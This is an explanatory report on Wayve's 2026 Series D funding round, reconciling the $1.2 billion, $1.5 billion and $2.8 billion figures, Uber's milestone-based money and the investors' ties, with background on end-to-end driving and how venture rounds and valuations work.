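# Wayve's 2026 funding round: size, investors and valuation

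## Wayve and how venture funding rounds work

On 25 February 2026 Wayve, a London company that develops self-driving software, announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a Series D, the fourth in its lettered series of share sales to investors. The investment firms Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 led the round, which valued the company at $8.6 billion, including the new money. Wayve (2026) said the funding would help it move from research to commercial deployment, with robotaxi trials with Uber in 2026 and supervised driving software in consumer cars from 2027. The $2.8 billion figure in mid-2026 coverage, such as Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), published on 1 July, is the total Wayve has raised since its founding, not the size of a round held that summer.

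### From a Cambridge laboratory to London

Alex Kendall and Amar Shah founded Wayve in 2017 while they were engineering doctoral students at Cambridge. Kendall worked in Roberto Cipolla's Machine Intelligence group and Shah in Zoubin Ghahramani's Machine Learning group, according to the University of Cambridge's *Wayve unveils self-driving car trials in central London*. Shah was the first chief executive, and Kendall now holds the post.

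Kendall's research was in computer vision. With Cipolla and Vijay Badrinarayanan, now Wayve's vice-president of AI, he had written a paper on SegNet, a neural network that labels every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, pedestrian or tree. SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving cars*, an admiring profile by one of Wayve's investors, traces the company's founding idea to that work. The network had needed only 300 labelled images from Cambridge to handle road scenes around the world, and Kendall came to believe that a network could also learn to drive.

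For the first public test, described in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) fitted a two-seat electric Renault Twizy with a single forward-facing camera and trained it to follow a lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. The network took in the camera image, speed and steering angle, and produced a new steering angle and a target speed. Its only feedback was how far the car travelled before the safety driver took over. It learned the task in a handful of attempts, without a map or written lane rules. Kendall and colleagues pointed out that such a reward might teach a car to avoid harder manoeuvres, such as a right turn in Britain. Following a quiet country lane is also only a small part of driving.

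Wayve moved to London around the time of its Series A in 2019. According to SoftBank Vision Fund, Wayve has roughly 1,000 staff, about half of them engineers working on the product.

### End-to-end driving

When Wayve started, the leading self-driving projects divided the job into modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual sequence. Sensors collect data, and a localisation layer locates the car on a high-definition map, a detailed stored model of the road's shape and features. A perception module then detects and classifies objects, a prediction module forecasts their movements over the next several seconds, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers build and tune each module separately and write many of the rules by hand.

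A modular system is comparatively easy to debug, because engineers can find the module that failed and replace it. But it handles unusual situations badly, because nobody can write a rule for everything that might happen on a street, maps go out of date, and each module passes on only the information its designers thought to include. *Reimagining an autonomous vehicle* (Hawke, E and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Wayve researchers, gives the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle. A perception module with a fixed list of categories may misclassify that person, and the planner then plans using the wrong category.

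In end-to-end driving, a trained neural network turns sensor data into driving decisions, with few or no hand-written rules. Engineers train the whole network together by measuring the error in its driving output and using it to adjust every layer, so the network learns to pick out whatever in the image helps it drive. Nebot and Berrio Perez explain that training commonly has two stages. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers. Because recordings of ordinary driving contain few dangerous moments, engineers then train it on rare and simulated scenarios and reward safe margins, smoothness and less need for human intervention. Such a design can still include some conventional engineering. Hawke and colleagues considered classical control methods very effective for keeping a car on a path once the network has chosen it.

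The use of end-to-end AI for driving predates 2017, when Wayve says it pioneered the approach. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) starts its history with ALVINN, an early neural-network driving system, and NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which had learned to steer from camera images by 2016. Wayve stood out by building a company on the approach while much larger competitors were spending billions on modular systems.

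The commercial attraction is a lower cost of entering a new city, because a company that needs no high-definition map can skip surveying streets and coding local quirks. Wayve reports that in 2025 it drove in more than 500 cities without tuning the software for any of them, and that it had no earlier local data for 219 of them. These were the company's own tests, and its funding announcement doesn't include how often a human had to intervene. Engineers also find it harder to tell why an end-to-end network chose a particular path, and Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, says such models alone cannot guarantee safety at scale.

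### What L2+, L3 and L4 mean

The usual scale for driving automation, from the engineering standards body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The most important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Autovista24's *Levels of autonomy refined to prevent misinterpretation* (2021) explains that, since a 2021 revision, SAE has classed Levels 1 and 2 as driver support and only Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving. Features at Levels 3 to 5 perform the complete driving task, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives this test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

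An L2+ car steers, navigates and responds to traffic while the driver, hands off the wheel, watches the road and stays ready to take over. The label is "unofficial", as an interviewer noted in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021). Some writers use "L2++" for systems that can handle most of a city journey under supervision. Koopman, in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, warns that manufacturers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems, and that drivers who overestimate the automation stop giving it the attention it requires.

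L3 ("eyes off") lets the driver look away in set conditions, such as on certain motorways, but the driver must take back control when the car signals. An L4 car needs no driver within a set area or set conditions. If something fails, it must bring itself to a safe state even if nobody responds. Any system that can always do this is L4, even if its maker calls it something else.

Wayve's consumer product starts at L2+. Its robotaxi plan aims for L4, but the service has not started at that level. Wayve and Uber opened rides to the London public on 3 September and described them as supervised (Wayve, 2026). Lewis (2026) reported in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that drivers remain on board.

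### A supplier of software

Wayve licenses its driving software, the AI Driver, to carmakers, along with tools for adapting it to a particular brand or model. The software runs on the vehicle's own computer and sensors, and the carmaker builds and sells the car. Nissan signed a production agreement in 2025 for cars due from its 2027 fiscal year, and Mercedes-Benz followed in September 2026 with a deal to put the AI Driver in its cars within two years, according to *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars* (Lambert, 2026).

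In the robotaxi plan, a carmaker supplies an L4-capable vehicle, Wayve supplies the AI Driver, and Uber owns and operates the fleet. Wayve therefore does not have to buy, store or clean thousands of cars, which it presents as a way to expand with less capital.

SoftBank Vision Fund, an investor in Wayve, describes a possible market in which Wayve could sell licences worth thousands of dollars per vehicle to manufacturers that make millions of cars a year. At an assumed $2,000 per car, one million cars would bring in $2 billion. Actual revenue depends on how many models carmakers equip and when those models go on sale, which Wayve doesn't control.

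Waymo largely operates its own ride service, which by mid-2026 offered paid rides in about a dozen cities. It now uses end-to-end AI too, but keeps maps and written rules alongside it. *Wayve raises $1.2B with plans to bring robotaxis to London* (Demaitre, 2026) lists a $16 billion investment in Waymo in the first weeks of 2026, about thirteen times the size of Wayve's round.

Tesla develops driving software for the cars it builds and sells. It moved to an end-to-end network in 2024 and relies on cameras alone. Wayve supplies competing carmakers, so it designs its software for many combinations of sensors and chips. In September 2026, Tesla put a few of its own driverless Cybercabs into paid robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, at a launch closed to the press and public, according to The Information's *In London, Wayve Launched Its Own Robotaxi*.

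### How a funding round works

A private company has no shares on a public stock exchange. It raises money by negotiating with a limited group of investors and selling them new shares. Each sale is a round, and the letters A, B, C and D mark successive rounds.

Take an invented company with 80 million shares that wants to raise $200 million. It first looks for a lead investor, one that negotiates the price and terms and usually puts in a large share of the money. The two sides agree that the company is worth $800 million before any new money arrives. This is the pre-money valuation, and it fixes the share price:

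$800 million ÷ 80 million shares = $10 per share

The company then creates 20 million new shares. The lead buys 12 million of them for $120 million, and other investors buy the remaining 8 million at the same price. The post-money valuation is the price per new share times all the shares that now exist:

$10 × 100 million shares = $1 billion

Adding the new money to the pre-money valuation gives the same figure. The new investors own 20 per cent of the company, their $200 million divided by $1 billion. A founder with 8 million shares has sold nothing, but her stake has fallen from 10 per cent to 8 per cent because there are more shares, which investors call dilution. The new investors have paid only $200 million in cash. The other $800 million of the valuation is the number of older shares multiplied by the price of the new ones.

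Wayve's $8.6 billion is a post-money valuation. Weil, the law firm that advised Balderton on the deal, describes it as including the new funds.

The investors who join a lead are either financial or strategic. A financial investor, such as a venture fund or pension plan, seeks a return on its shares. A strategic investor also does business with the company, such as a carmaker that plans to install the company's software. Three financial investors led Wayve's Series D, and strategic investors also bought shares.

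Other deals often follow a round, and news reports can easily fold them into its total. The table continues the invented example.

| Event | Cash the company receives | Shares afterwards | Value at $10 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The round closes | $200 million | 100 million | $1,000 million |
| A chipmaker joins later and buys 2 million new shares | $20 million | 102 million | $1,020 million |
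| A taxi firm promises $50 million once 1,000 cars are in service | Nothing yet | 102 million | $1,020 million |
| Employees sell 1 million of their own shares for $10 million | Nothing | 102 million | $1,020 million |

The chipmaker's purchase is an extension, which is investment added to a round after its first announcement. The example keeps the price at $10, though the parties to a real extension may agree on a different price. Wayve extended its Series D with $60 million from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures $60 million from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures*. Uber similarly added money in August 2024 to that year's $1.05 billion Series C. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve secures strategic investment from Uber to further develop autonomous vehicle tech* put the total raised by then at more than $1.3 billion, so a figure of $2.8 billion in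 2026 has to be cumulative.

The taxi firm's promise is an example of milestone-based capital, money an investor provides only if the company reaches agreed targets. If the 1,000 cars never enter service, the firm does not have to pay the $50 million. Uber made a commitment of this kind to Wayve in addition to investing in the Series D. BusinessCloud reports the amount as $300 million, and Wayve includes it in the $1.5 billion it describes as "secured".

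The employees' deal is a secondary sale, a sale of existing shares in which the sellers keep the proceeds. Wayve's staff began one in July 2026, offering $85 million of their shares on the London Stock Exchange's Private Securities Market, a regulated venue where holders of private-company shares can sell without waiting for a flotation or takeover. Young (2026) reported in *Wayve staff cash in $85m in UK's first private market share sale* that it was the first employee share sale there. The sale gave Wayve no new money for developing its software.

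## How the $1.2 billion, $1.5 billion and $2.8 billion figures fit together

Wayve's February announcement gives two totals, $1.2 billion "raised" and $1.5 billion "secured". *Wayve secures $1.5B to deploy its global autonomy platform*, the copy of the announcement published by Balderton, one of the lead investors, gives $1.2 billion as the size of the Series D and includes Uber's milestone-based capital in the $1.5 billion. Reuters added what Wayve had raised in earlier years to reach $2.8 billion.

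### Adding up the totals

Wayve's law firm, Latham & Watkins, described the Series D as closed on the day of the announcement (*Latham Advises Wayve as the UK Self-Driving Firm Secures US$1.5 Billion*, 2026). Uber bought some of the shares, but the announcement doesn't break the round down by investor.

Uber's conditional money comes on top. The announcement gives no amount for it and only places it "within the broader $1.5 billion", so a reader has to subtract:

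$1.5 billion − $1.2 billion = $300 million

Korosec (2026), in *Self-driving tech startup Wayve raises $1.2B from Nvidia, Uber, and three automakers*, reported the same $300 million and wrote that the total "could reach" $1.5 billion, a more exact wording than "secured". If Uber pays the $300 million in full, its total investment in Wayve will be larger than that, because it also invested in the Series C and Series D.

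Reuters' $2.8 billion leaves $1.3 billion for everything before 2026, in line with the 2024 count by AutoTechInsight. The full sum is:

$1.2 billion (Series D) + $0.3 billion (Uber's conditional money) + $1.3 billion (before 2026) = $2.8 billion

Reuters called the $2.8 billion the "total raised so far", although Uber had not yet invested the conditional part. In the 1 July article that Claims Journal carried, Reuters wrote that Wayve had "pulled in" the same amount. By then Wayve had also received $60 million from three chipmakers in the April extension. That brings the total to $2.86 billion, which would normally round to $2.9 billion. The July figure could include the extension if the unrounded February total was a little under $2.8 billion, but Reuters more likely reused its earlier number.

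The table gives each total with and without the two items that cause the confusion.

| Total | Without the April extension | With the April extension |
|---|---|---|
| Series D only | $1.2 billion | $1.26 billion |
| Series D and Uber's conditional $300 million | $1.5 billion | $1.56 billion |
| All funding since 2017, without Uber's conditional $300 million | $2.5 billion | $2.56 billion |
| All funding since 2017, with Uber's conditional $300 million | $2.8 billion | $2.86 billion |

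If Uber has not yet paid any of the $300 million, Wayve has raised about $2.56 billion since its founding. The second decimal place is approximate because most published amounts are round numbers. The employee share sale in July does not add to any of these totals.

The totals also exclude the cost of buying the robotaxis, which Uber or its backers pay separately from Uber's investment in Wayve.

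### What Uber's $300 million depends on

Uber's milestone-based capital depends on Wayve's software going into service in robotaxis on Uber's network, starting in London, according to Korosec. According to the announcement, the money will support deployments over several years, and the two companies plan to reach more than 10 markets. In a notice a day later, Uber's lawyers at Cooley (2026) distinguished the two investments, writing that Uber "invested" in the Series D and "will also invest" the milestone-based capital.

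Wayve and Uber don't appear to have published the milestones. A milestone could be the opening of a service, a set number of cars or cities, or the first trips without a human supervisor, and these could be years apart. It is also unclear whether Uber pays in instalments or the promise expires if Wayve is late.

If the milestones are based on the number of cities, the timing of payments depends on the rollout schedule. Kendall told Reuters in February that Wayve would start robotaxi services with Uber in 10 cities during 2026. The announcement itself gives a date only for London, in 2026, and says other places will follow. On 5 August, Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, listed the launches due in the rest of the year and named only London and Tokyo for Wayve. On that schedule, any payment that depends on the wider rollout would come after 2026.

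It is also unclear what Uber gets for its money. On the same call with analysts, Uber's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief financial officer, Balaji Krishnamurthy, described the company's stakes in self-driving software developers as typically "equity investments with clear milestones". Uber will therefore probably receive more Wayve shares, but their price is unknown. If the contract fixes the Series D price and Wayve's shares have doubled in value by the time it reaches the milestones, Uber would pay $300 million for shares worth $600 million. If the contract instead uses the price at the time of payment, Uber would get no discount, and Wayve would give up half as many shares for the same cash.

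The drawback of the $300 million in milestone-based capital is that Wayve must pay for the engineering, testing and safety work needed to put a robotaxi into service before it receives the money. This makes the capital more of a reward for a successful rollout than a reserve for funding one. If a launch is delayed, the payment is delayed too, while the delay adds to Wayve's costs.

### Uber's deals with Waabi and other developers

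Four weeks before Wayve's announcement, Uber made a similar promise to Waabi, a Canadian self-driving truck company that was moving into robotaxis. Axios' *Self-driving truck company Waabi raises $1B to expand into robotaxis* (2026) reported a $750 million Series C and another $250 million from Uber that depends on milestones in a robotaxi partnership.

| | Waabi, January 2026 | Wayve, February 2026 |
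|---|---|---|
| Funding round | $750 million (Series C) | $1.2 billion (Series D) |
| Uber's conditional money | $250 million | $300 million |
| Combined figure | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Conditional share of the combined figure | 25% | 20% |

The Wayve and Waabi deals have the same structure, and both headline figures include money the company may never receive. Axios wrote in its opening sentence that Waabi had secured "up to" $1 billion, but left "up to" out of the headline. Wayve announced its $1.5 billion without that qualification. Conditional money is a slightly smaller share of Wayve's total, and without it Wayve's round is 60 per cent larger than Waabi's.

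Tying payments to milestones reduces Uber's risk if a partner fails to deliver, which matters with a company like Waabi that is new to carrying passengers. Krishnamurthy told analysts that the milestones also let Uber see how a partner's plans are progressing and put Uber at the "front of the line" when the technology is ready for commercial use. Uber's involvement can help the partner before any conditional payment arrives, by persuading others to invest. By Krishnamurthy's count, Uber's partners had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber had put in. That figure is an average across partners, and it doesn't show how much they would have raised without Uber.

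Uber has promised Waabi and Wayve a total of $550 million, a small part of the $10 billion it plans to invest in self-driving vehicles over several years. The $10 billion also includes support for fleet operations, property and commitments to buy vehicles.

More is known about Uber's terms with Nuro, an American company that licenses self-driving software. AutoTechInsight's *Uber commits nearly $500 million to Nuro in robo-taxi partnership with Lucid*, citing a Reuters report based on two sources, put Uber's commitment at close to $500 million, part of it paid in instalments as Nuro meets milestones. According to Quartz (2026), the remaining money depends on Nuro's cars operating without a human behind the wheel, carrying passengers without one, and serving a wider area. Uber and Nuro declined to comment. Particle.news' *Uber Commits Nearly $500 Million to Nuro to Back 35,000‑Vehicle Robotaxi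 Plan*, a summary of press reports, adds that Uber had already released the first milestone payments. Nuro was still testing with safety drivers at the time.

If Wayve's contract resembles Nuro's, Uber could pay an early instalment while the cars in London still have a supervisor on board, and hold back the rest until they drive without one. This is a guess based on Nuro's reported terms, and Uber's contracts may differ considerably.

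Even less is public about the terms of an earlier deal. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Nebius to Invest Up to $375 Million in Robotaxi Firm* (2025) reported that Uber and the cloud company Nebius would put as much as $375 million into Avride, Nebius's self-driving subsidiary. A spokesperson confirmed that part of the money depended on milestones but didn't describe them. The total also included "commercial commitments" as well as investment, so not all of it was for buying shares.

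### Whether Uber has paid any of it

No payment from the $300 million appears to be on the public record. Uber's *Form 10-Q* (2026) covers January to March, when Wayve closed the Series D, but neither the notes to the accounts nor management's discussion of the results mentions Wayve by name.

The passage on commitments lists other deals. Uber had signed a cloud-computing contract with a minimum spend of $1.1 billion. It had also agreed to buy, or have its fleet operators buy, at least 20,000 Lucid cars with Nuro's driving system, and in April it raised its commitment to Lucid to at least 35,000 vehicles. Uber reported no other material change to its contractual obligations outside the ordinary course of business since its annual report, filed 12 days before Wayve's announcement.

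Wayve's absence from that list doesn't give reason to doubt the promise. Khosrowshahi put the price of the Lucid car at $70,000 to $80,000, so 35,000 of them would cost roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion, eight or nine times Uber's commitment to Wayve. Uber had about $60 billion in total assets at the end of March, so it could reasonably consider a $300 million obligation that falls due only if another company succeeds too small to list.

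The cash-flow statement is more useful because it sets a rough ceiling. Uber spent $332 million in the quarter on "non-marketable equity securities", its term for shares in private companies with no readily available market value, up from $179 million in the same quarter of 2025. The $332 million covers all such companies, and Uber doesn't break it down.

If Uber had bought its Series D shares and paid the entire $300 million by the end of March, those shares and all its other investments in private companies that quarter could have cost no more than $32 million in total. That is possible but very unlikely, and the London service did not open until September. The ceiling applies only if Uber pays for shares in cash, and it doesn't rule out a small early instalment.

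In August, Krishnamurthy described the $10 billion plan without giving an amount for each partner. Uber and Wayve have since opened supervised rides in London, the first deployment on the route Korosec described. Neither company appears to have disclosed the terms that determine whether a service with a human supervisor meets the first milestone.

### Misreported amounts

Business Weekly's *Wayve raises fresh Series D cash to boost haul to $8.8bn* (2026) overstates the total Wayve had raised. The correct figure on the same basis is $2.8 billion, so the error may be a single wrong digit or a confusion with the $8.6 billion valuation. If $8.8 billion were right, Wayve would have raised $7.3 billion before the February deal, more than five times the amount on record.

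The Next Web's *AMD, Arm, and Qualcomm invest $60M in Wayve* reported that the chipmakers' money brought the Series D "to $1.2 billion", but the round had already reached that amount in February, so the extension took it to about $1.26 billion. The same article gave Wayve's total funding, including previous rounds, as about $1.5 billion. That total is too low, because the $1.05 billion Series C and the $1.2 billion Series D alone add up to $2.25 billion. The figure seems to be the $1.5 billion "secured" in February, mistaken for a total since the company's founding.

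Calling the round "led by Nvidia" is also wrong, because Wayve listed Nvidia as a participant, not a lead investor. The confusion is understandable, since Korosec's headline put Nvidia first and Nvidia had said in 2025 that it was considering investing $500 million in Wayve's next round. Korosec reported that Kendall would not disclose how much Nvidia eventually invested.

Wayve is British but announced the deal in US dollars, so writing the $1.5 billion as "£1.5bn" overstates it by about a third. At roughly $1.3 to the pound, £1.5 billion would be close to $2 billion.

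The July coverage could also wrongly suggest a new round. *Wayve获28亿美元融资 AI自动驾驶获车企青睐* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, has a headline that translates as "Wayve obtains $2.8 billion in financing". The article's first sentence makes clear that the amount is cumulative, but a reader who saw only the headline would take it for a single deal more than twice the size of the Series D.

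Wayve does not appear to have announced another funding round between the April extension and early December 2026. In November, it signed a multiyear agreement to buy computing capacity from the cloud provider CoreWeave for training and testing the AI Driver. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Agrees to Supply Cloud Computing for Wayve's AI Driver* (2026) describes no investment in Wayve as part of the deal.

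## Who invested and what ties them to Wayve

Wayve named 14 investors in February 2026 and added three more in April. Eight of the original 14 are financial investors and six are strategic. Wayve also mentioned "other global institutional investors" without naming them. Of the original 14, only the British Business Bank appears to have published what it paid for its Series D shares, so it is unclear who supplied most of the money.

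### The lead investors

Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 all had ties to Wayve before they led the Series D. Eclipse, an American venture capital firm, first invested in 2019, the year of the Series A. Eclipse partner Seth Winterroth recalled that end-to-end driving "appeared contrarian" at the time.

Balderton, a London venture firm, has backed Wayve since its "early days", according to its general partner Suranga Chandratillake. Balderton invests through funds raised from outside investors such as pension plans and governments. In 2019 the British Business Bank, the UK government's development bank, put money into one of these funds, Fund VI. The British state therefore had an indirect interest in Wayve well before it bought shares directly.

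SoftBank Vision Fund 2 belongs to SoftBank Group, a Japanese investment company. SoftBank led Wayve's $1.05 billion Series C in 2024, according to its law firm, Morrison Foerster (2024). None of the three lead investors appears to have disclosed the size of its stake or how much it added in February.

### The other financial investors

Wayve announced "new investment" from Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, Baillie Gifford, the British Business Bank, Icehouse Ventures and Schroders Capital. Korosec called them "new investors", but at least one, Baillie Gifford, had invested before. The Edinburgh fund manager runs the Schiehallion Fund, a London-listed company that buys stakes in large private businesses. The fund first invested in Wayve in January 2022, according to Baillie Gifford's *Wayve* (2025).

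The Schiehallion Fund's *Valuation as at 30 November 2025* (2025) lists its Wayve holding as Series B preferred shares worth $53.8 million. Preferred shares usually carry extra rights, such as being repaid first if the company is sold at a low price. The fund's *Schiehallion Fund Annual Financial Report* (2026) valued the same holding at $72.8 million on 31 January 2026, twice its value a year earlier. The fund made no net purchases of Wayve shares that year, so the increase came from revaluation, perhaps helped by a stronger pound.

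The $72.8 million is therefore the value of an earlier stake, not Baillie Gifford's contribution to the Series D. The fund's financial year ended before the round closed, and Baillie Gifford may have bought the new shares through a different fund. Schiehallion also holds $23.6 million of shares in Nuro, which competes with Wayve to license driving software.

Ontario Teachers' invested through Teachers' Venture Growth, its arm for late-stage private companies. The pension plan had net assets of C$269.6 billion in mid-2025 and serves 343,000 working members and pensioners, according to its lawyers at Goodwin (2026). Even a $100 million investment would have been about 0.05 per cent of those assets, which could be too small for the plan to list separately.

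Icehouse Ventures is a New Zealand venture firm, and Schroders Capital is the private-markets arm of the London fund manager Schroders. Neither appears to have published how much it invested.

### The British Business Bank and the shortage of British money

The British Business Bank invested £25 million, one of its largest direct share purchases. That was about $34 million at April's exchange rate, or roughly 3 per cent of the Series D. At the round's price, the investment bought about 0.4 per cent of Wayve.

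The bank began investing directly in companies alongside venture funds in 2021 and had 45 in its portfolio by the time of the Wayve deal. In 2025 its financial capacity rose to £25.6 billion, and reforms allowed it to make larger investments. It argues that companies like Wayve "deserve deeper domestic backing" but that British institutions too often don't invest in later rounds. It hopes that buying shares itself will encourage those institutions to follow and give taxpayers part of any gain.

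Figures for the first half of 2026 support the bank's diagnosis. Young (2026) reported in *Start-ups raise record $17bn but British money misses the party* that British start-ups raised a record $17 billion, but only 16 per cent of large rounds involved British investors. Research by Barclays and the data company Beauhurst found that AI companies made up 44 per cent of foreign-backed deals (Business Quarter, *Foreign investors put nearly £10bn into UK growth companies*, 2026).

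Investments like the bank's may not change this. Common Wealth's *We Aren't the Champions*, an October 2026 think-tank briefing, argues that efforts to build up British start-ups will keep failing while the country's venture capital market remains subordinate to America's. If that is right, the bank can buy small stakes in successful companies without changing who owns most of them.

Wayve is an unusual example of the problem because several British investors joined its round. Balderton helped lead it, and Baillie Gifford and Schroders Capital bought shares. But the bank's £25 million is the only British investment whose size has been published, so the domestic share of the $1.2 billion could be substantial or very small. A London venture firm may also be investing money it raised abroad.

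The round would almost certainly have closed without the bank, since £25 million is such a small part of it. The stronger case for the investment is the return to taxpayers, who would have a paper gain of £25 million if Wayve's shares doubled in value. There is little sign so far that the bank drew in other British institutions, and two of the most prominent British investors in the round, Balderton and Baillie Gifford, already had ties to Wayve.

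### Microsoft, Nvidia and Uber

Microsoft was already an investor when Wayve raised its Series C. It also supplies Wayve with computing through its cloud business, Azure. *Mercedes-Benz is putting a British AI driver into its production cars* (Popa, 2026) reported that Wayve trains the AI Driver on Nvidia hardware in Azure's data centres. Wayve therefore pays Microsoft to use chips made by Nvidia, another shareholder. In November, Wayve agreed to rent Nvidia processors from CoreWeave as well.

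Nvidia's processors train Wayve's neural network in data centres, and its in-car computer, Drive AGX Thor, runs the software in Wayve's newest vehicle platform, Gen 3. Wayve designed that platform for eyes-off and driverless operation. The companies have worked together since 2018, according to Leggett (2025) in *Nvidia eyes new $500m investment in UK autonomous tech group Wayve*. Nvidia became a shareholder in 2024, in the Series C.

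Uber first bought Wayve shares in 2024, for an undisclosed sum, according to Reuters. It also invested in the Series D and promised the additional, conditional $300 million. Uber is to supply passengers through its ride-hailing app and to own and run the cars. Wayve has no taxi business of its own, so it needs this more than it needs another source of cash. Uber is less dependent on Wayve because it has invested in several competing developers.

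### Nvidia's proposed $500 million

In September 2025 Wayve announced that Nvidia had signed a letter of intent to "evaluate a $500 million strategic investment" in its next round, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Letters of intent are usually not binding, and this one covered only an evaluation of the investment.

EVMagz reported that the possible investment was part of a £2 billion pledge to British AI companies that Nvidia announced that week. Nvidia said the pledge would also involve several venture firms, including Balderton. Nvidia did not comment on the letter to Wayve.

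The letter raised expectations for the round. Ashish Patel, an investment banker at Houlihan Lokey, told Robotics and Automation News (2025) that Wayve might raise as much as $2 billion. The Series D came to $1.2 billion. Patel's figure was an outside estimate, so the difference doesn't show that Nvidia invested less than it had planned.

When Korosec asked in February, Kendall would not disclose how much Nvidia had invested or whether it was close to $500 million, which would have been 42 per cent of the Series D. Nvidia probably invested less, since it did not lead the round, though a strategic investor can put in a large sum and leave the negotiation to others. Nvidia considered investing $500 million, but there is no public evidence that it invested that much.

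### Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis

The carmakers build the vehicles Wayve needs for its software, and they invested at different stages of their dealings with the company. According to Just Auto, Nissan had already signed "definitive agreements" in 2025 to use Wayve's technology in its ProPILOT driver-assistance system. Nissan's chief executive, Ivan Espinosa, said the investment "deepens our partnership".

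Mercedes-Benz bought shares in February 2026 and signed a production agreement in September. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, was at an even earlier stage with Wayve when it invested. Its chief executive, Antonio Filosa, spoke in February of "strong potential for collaboration", and Wayve's announcement listed a production contract only with Nissan.

None of these ties is exclusive, so a carmaker with shares in Wayve can still choose a competitor's system for its next model. Lambert counted three driving systems in use at Mercedes-Benz. One of them, the company's own Drive Pilot, lets the driver look away from the road on German motorways under strict conditions, but the Wayve deal does not offer this.

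Some of the shareholders also work with one another. In March 2026, Uber and Nissan signed a memorandum of understanding with Wayve for a robotaxi pilot in Tokyo that would use Nissan's cars, Wayve's software and Uber's app.

### The April extension

On 15 April 2026 Wayve added $60 million (about £44 million; UKTN, 2026) from AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures, the investment arm of the chipmaker Qualcomm. Wayve said the money would help it fit the AI Driver to more kinds of in-car computer and continue putting it into production vehicles (Sharecast News, 2026). The three companies did not publish how much each invested.

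Wayve tells carmakers that its software can run on whatever chip they already use, but engineers have to adapt it to each one. The software, called the AI Driver, is a smaller network that Wayve derives from a much larger one in its data centres. It has to produce driving decisions many times a second within the memory and power limits of a car's computer. Each family of chips has its own programming tools and is faster at some calculations than others, so for a new chip engineers have to convert the network, tune it and test again that the car drives safely.

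Carmakers often choose a chip years before a model goes on sale. If Wayve's software doesn't yet run on that chip, the carmaker must redesign the car's computer or buy software elsewhere. "Automakers need design choice and supply chain flexibility", Kendall said when Wayve announced the extension. City AM's *Wayve lands AMD, Arm and Qualcomm cash* also reported that carmakers want systems that work across several types of vehicle and don't depend on one specialised set of hardware.

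Qualcomm began this work before it invested. In March, the two companies announced a version of Wayve's AI Driver that comes ready to run on Snapdragon Ride, Qualcomm's computing platform for cars, alongside Qualcomm's active safety software. This spares carmakers much of the integration work. It also helps Qualcomm, because carmakers can choose Wayve without also buying Nvidia's in-car computer.

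The Next Web exaggerated when it wrote that, with Nvidia, Wayve now had investors behind "essentially every compute platform an automaker might deploy". Mobileye sells its own driving chips to many carmakers, and Tesla designs the chips for its cars. The four companies also overlap, because Arm mainly licenses processor designs to other chipmakers, including Nvidia and Qualcomm.

Arm, one of the three chipmakers that joined in April, also had close ties to a February investor. SoftBank, one of the funds that led the round, bought Arm in 2016 and remained its majority owner after Arm listed its shares in 2023.

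The extension makes Wayve's claim to work with any chip more believable, but it is small compared with the company's reliance on Nvidia. The Nissan robotaxi prototype shown at Nvidia's conference in March ran the AI Driver on two of Nvidia's Thor processors. Production cars running on AMD or Qualcomm hardware would be better evidence of independence from Nvidia than AMD or Qualcomm owning shares in Wayve.

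### What the investors have disclosed

| Investor | Published figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank | £25 million (about $34 million) | Series D shares |
| AMD, Arm and Qualcomm Ventures | $60 million together | Shares in the April extension |
| The Schiehallion Fund (Baillie Gifford) | $72.8 million on 31 January 2026 | Value of shares it held before the Series D |
| Uber | $300 million, conditional | Possible future investment, on top of undisclosed purchases in 2024 and the Series D |
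| Nvidia | $500 million, under evaluation in 2025 | A proposal; the final amount is undisclosed |
| Eclipse, Balderton and SoftBank Vision Fund 2 | None | |
| Ontario Teachers', Icehouse Ventures and Schroders Capital | None | |
| Microsoft, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis | None | |

Only the first two rows list confirmed purchases of Series D shares at a known cost. These total about $94 million, or 7 per cent of the extended round.

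Company filings provide little information about how much each investor put in. Schiehallion, a listed fund, publishes a value for every holding, but a carmaker or technology company can usually group a small stake in a private business with its other investments. The law firms that advised Balderton and Ontario Teachers' announced their work on the deal but did not say how much their clients invested.

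Ownership may have shifted slightly since then, because LSEG, the owner of the London Stock Exchange, hosted an employee share sale in July (LSEG, 2026).

### Customers and suppliers as shareholders

Wayve's shareholders include three customers, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Uber, which have agreed to use its software, and two suppliers, Microsoft and Nvidia, which sell it computing. Critics of AI financing often call such arrangements circular. Their concern is that customers may be buying partly because they are shareholders, which would make demand look stronger than it is, and that suppliers may accept a high share price because they expect to earn some of the money back in sales.

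In a hypothetical deal, a chipmaker buys $100 million of shares in a start-up, which spends $60 million of the money on the chipmaker's processors. If the processors cost $20 million to make, the chipmaker earns a $40 million profit on them, so in effect it pays $60 million for shares with a stated value of $100 million. It could therefore accept a share price that a pension plan would refuse. It also reports $60 million of revenue that came from its own investment.

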